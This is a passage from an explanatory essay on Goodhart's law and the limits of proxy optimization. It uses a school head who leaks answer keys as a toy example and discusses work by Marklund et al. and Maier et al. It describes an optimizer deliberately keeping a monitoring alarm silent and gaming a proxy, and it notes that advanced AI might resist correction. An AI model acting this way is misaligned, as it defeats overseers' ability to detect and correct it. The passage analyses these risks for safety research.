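An optimizer can also deliberately keep the alarm from going off, as the heater did when it made the temperature of the house unrelated to the weather. Suppose the head drills pupils and leaks more of the answer key to those who have had less drilling, so that T + 4L is the same for everyone. The head is now using two forbidden routes, but the alarm stays silent because the gap between the tests is unrelated to teaching. If the head loses money when the alarm goes off, avoiding it becomes part of what the head optimizes.

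Finally, the test needs many cases. Twenty pupils are enough to detect drilling because teaching varies among them. But if a head changes something for the whole school in one summer, the school provides only one case. To find a correlation, the designer would need other schools or later years, and there may be no later years if the optimizer acts only once.

### Charging the optimizer for changes to the graph

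A designer could penalize the optimizer for changing the causal structure instead of waiting for an alarm. One informal proposal is to predict the causal graph with and without the optimizer's action, then penalize the difference. This might work without knowledge of the true graph, since a change could still show up in the difference even if both predictions were wrong in the same way.

Suppose the head can install the program that displays the leaked answers on the pupils' screens. Installing it creates an arrow from L to M and raises the mean score from 10 to 40. If the head loses c points for each new arrow and installation takes no effort, the head will refrain only if c is more than 30. The designer has to set c without knowing how much the best route would raise the score.

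If the pupils can already use leaked answers, the penalty doesn't work, however large it is. The arrow from L to M has always existed, so leaking changes the value of L but not the graph. The pupils learn nothing whether or not the route already existed, but the head incurs the penalty only if it had to be built.

The comparison also fails if the model making the predictions doesn't include L. Both predicted graphs then omit the leak, so the difference between them is zero and the head receives no penalty. The comparison cancels shared omissions along with shared errors. Measures of this kind depend on the same causal model whose gaps made the optimizer dangerous.

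The penalty on new arrows has two further problems. Its size depends on how finely someone drew the graph, because a single arrow, such as the one from skill to score, can stand for a chain of steps. It also discourages good arrows, because it applies to all new ones. A head who starts a library that helps pupils teach themselves would incur the same penalty c as one who installs the program.

Another suggestion is to require the optimizer to explain how its plan would raise the proxy. If the explanation mentions the answer key, the designer can reject the plan without knowing how the head got the key. This is easier than listing every route, but it works only if the explanation is honest and the designer understands the field well enough to see which step is wrong.

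### Limiting the optimization itself

All these methods depend on a graph. A designer could instead limit how hard the optimizer pushes, whatever route it uses. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective leaves no good alternative. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
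- The proxy scores outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them.
- The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy.
- The true value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, and it is unrelated to which outcomes the agent can reach.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†. This threshold lies somewhere between the value of acting without any information and the value, usually much lower, that results when a capable agent pursues a random objective. If the proxy keeps performance at or above V†, it must carry at least

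(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ v)

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. The number v is the average true value that results from pursuing the best random objective, plus half its standard deviation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v.

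The designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to pick out enough good ones that at least one is likely to be reachable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the proxy has to pick out about a million. The factor 1/p is therefore how many times more good outcomes the proxy must pick out because the designer doesn't know the optimizer's routes in advance.

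Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on V†, v and p. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the KL term is 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or only about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger total for an AI agent that maintains software, suggesting that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL term depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a hundred is good, picking out a good one takes about 7 bits. For the KL term to reach a terabyte with V† = 0.5, v would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion, and nobody has measured v.

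The independence assumption also makes the designer's task look harder than it is, because it implies that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of an almost identical one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups with equal value. They argue that the bound barely improves, but they assume that all outcomes in a group are equally reachable, so that reaching the group is no easier than reaching one particular member. In practice, it is far easier to ensure that most pupils can read than to achieve any exact list of who can read what.

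They also prove a more hopeful result for constrained agents, called Goldilocks' law. The constrained agent maximizes λ times the expected proxy minus a penalty for moving away from a starting policy chosen without information. If some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others, then no matter how few bits the proxy may carry, some proxy and some λ above 0 let the agent do better than the starting policy.

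In a toy version of the school, the head starts with a 50 percent chance of teaching half-heartedly (skill 5, score 5), a 49.9 percent chance of teaching fully (skill 10, score 10), and a 0.1 percent chance of leaking (skill 0, score 40). Under this kind of constraint, the chance of each option becomes its starting chance multiplied by e^(λ × score), rescaled so that the chances add up to 1.

| λ | Chance of leaking | Mean score | Mean skill |
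|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percent | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 percent | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 percent | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | 37 percent | 20.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | 93 percent | 37.8 | 0.6 |

Moderate pressure helps the pupils slightly, but more pressure hurts them badly. The theorem shows only that a suitable λ exists, not how to find it or how much it will help. If leaking produced a score of 80 instead of 40, a λ of 0.1 would reduce mean skill to 3.4. The safe amount of pressure therefore depends on how much a route such as leaking raises the score, and the designer may not know that the route exists.

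Maier, Maier and David (2025) base their main argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* on this ignorance. The paper argues that training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite, and that the objective never fully captures what the developers want. Earlier results on Goodhart's law show that when the error in a proxy has a thicker tail than the goal, further optimization can make results worse by the standard of the goal. Nobody can write down the goal mathematically, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or predict when further optimization will start to do harm. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, which developers could impose by, for example, stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity.

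The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody can locate the breaking point" to "the system will probably cross it". Maier and colleagues note that mathematicians have proved the results about tails only for specific families of distributions, and they call the harmful case "a plausible default". They give reasons, mainly that the error can grow along the many dimensions the proxy leaves open, but no measurement. Their remedy has a related problem, because a designer can't leave a safety margin before a breaking point nobody can locate. They also propose no figure for the limit.

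A designer can sometimes find the breaking point by approaching it slowly. In the toy school, a designer who raises λ in small steps and watches the second test will see its mean rise to 7.9 and then fall to 5.4, and can step back after a bad year. This requires a measure that the head can't influence, steps small enough not to jump from 0.1 to 0.3, and damage that the designer can undo. Maier and colleagues expect the last condition to fail for advanced AI, because a system optimized past the breaking point may resist correction. Their case for setting a limit in advance is therefore much stronger for such systems than for a school.
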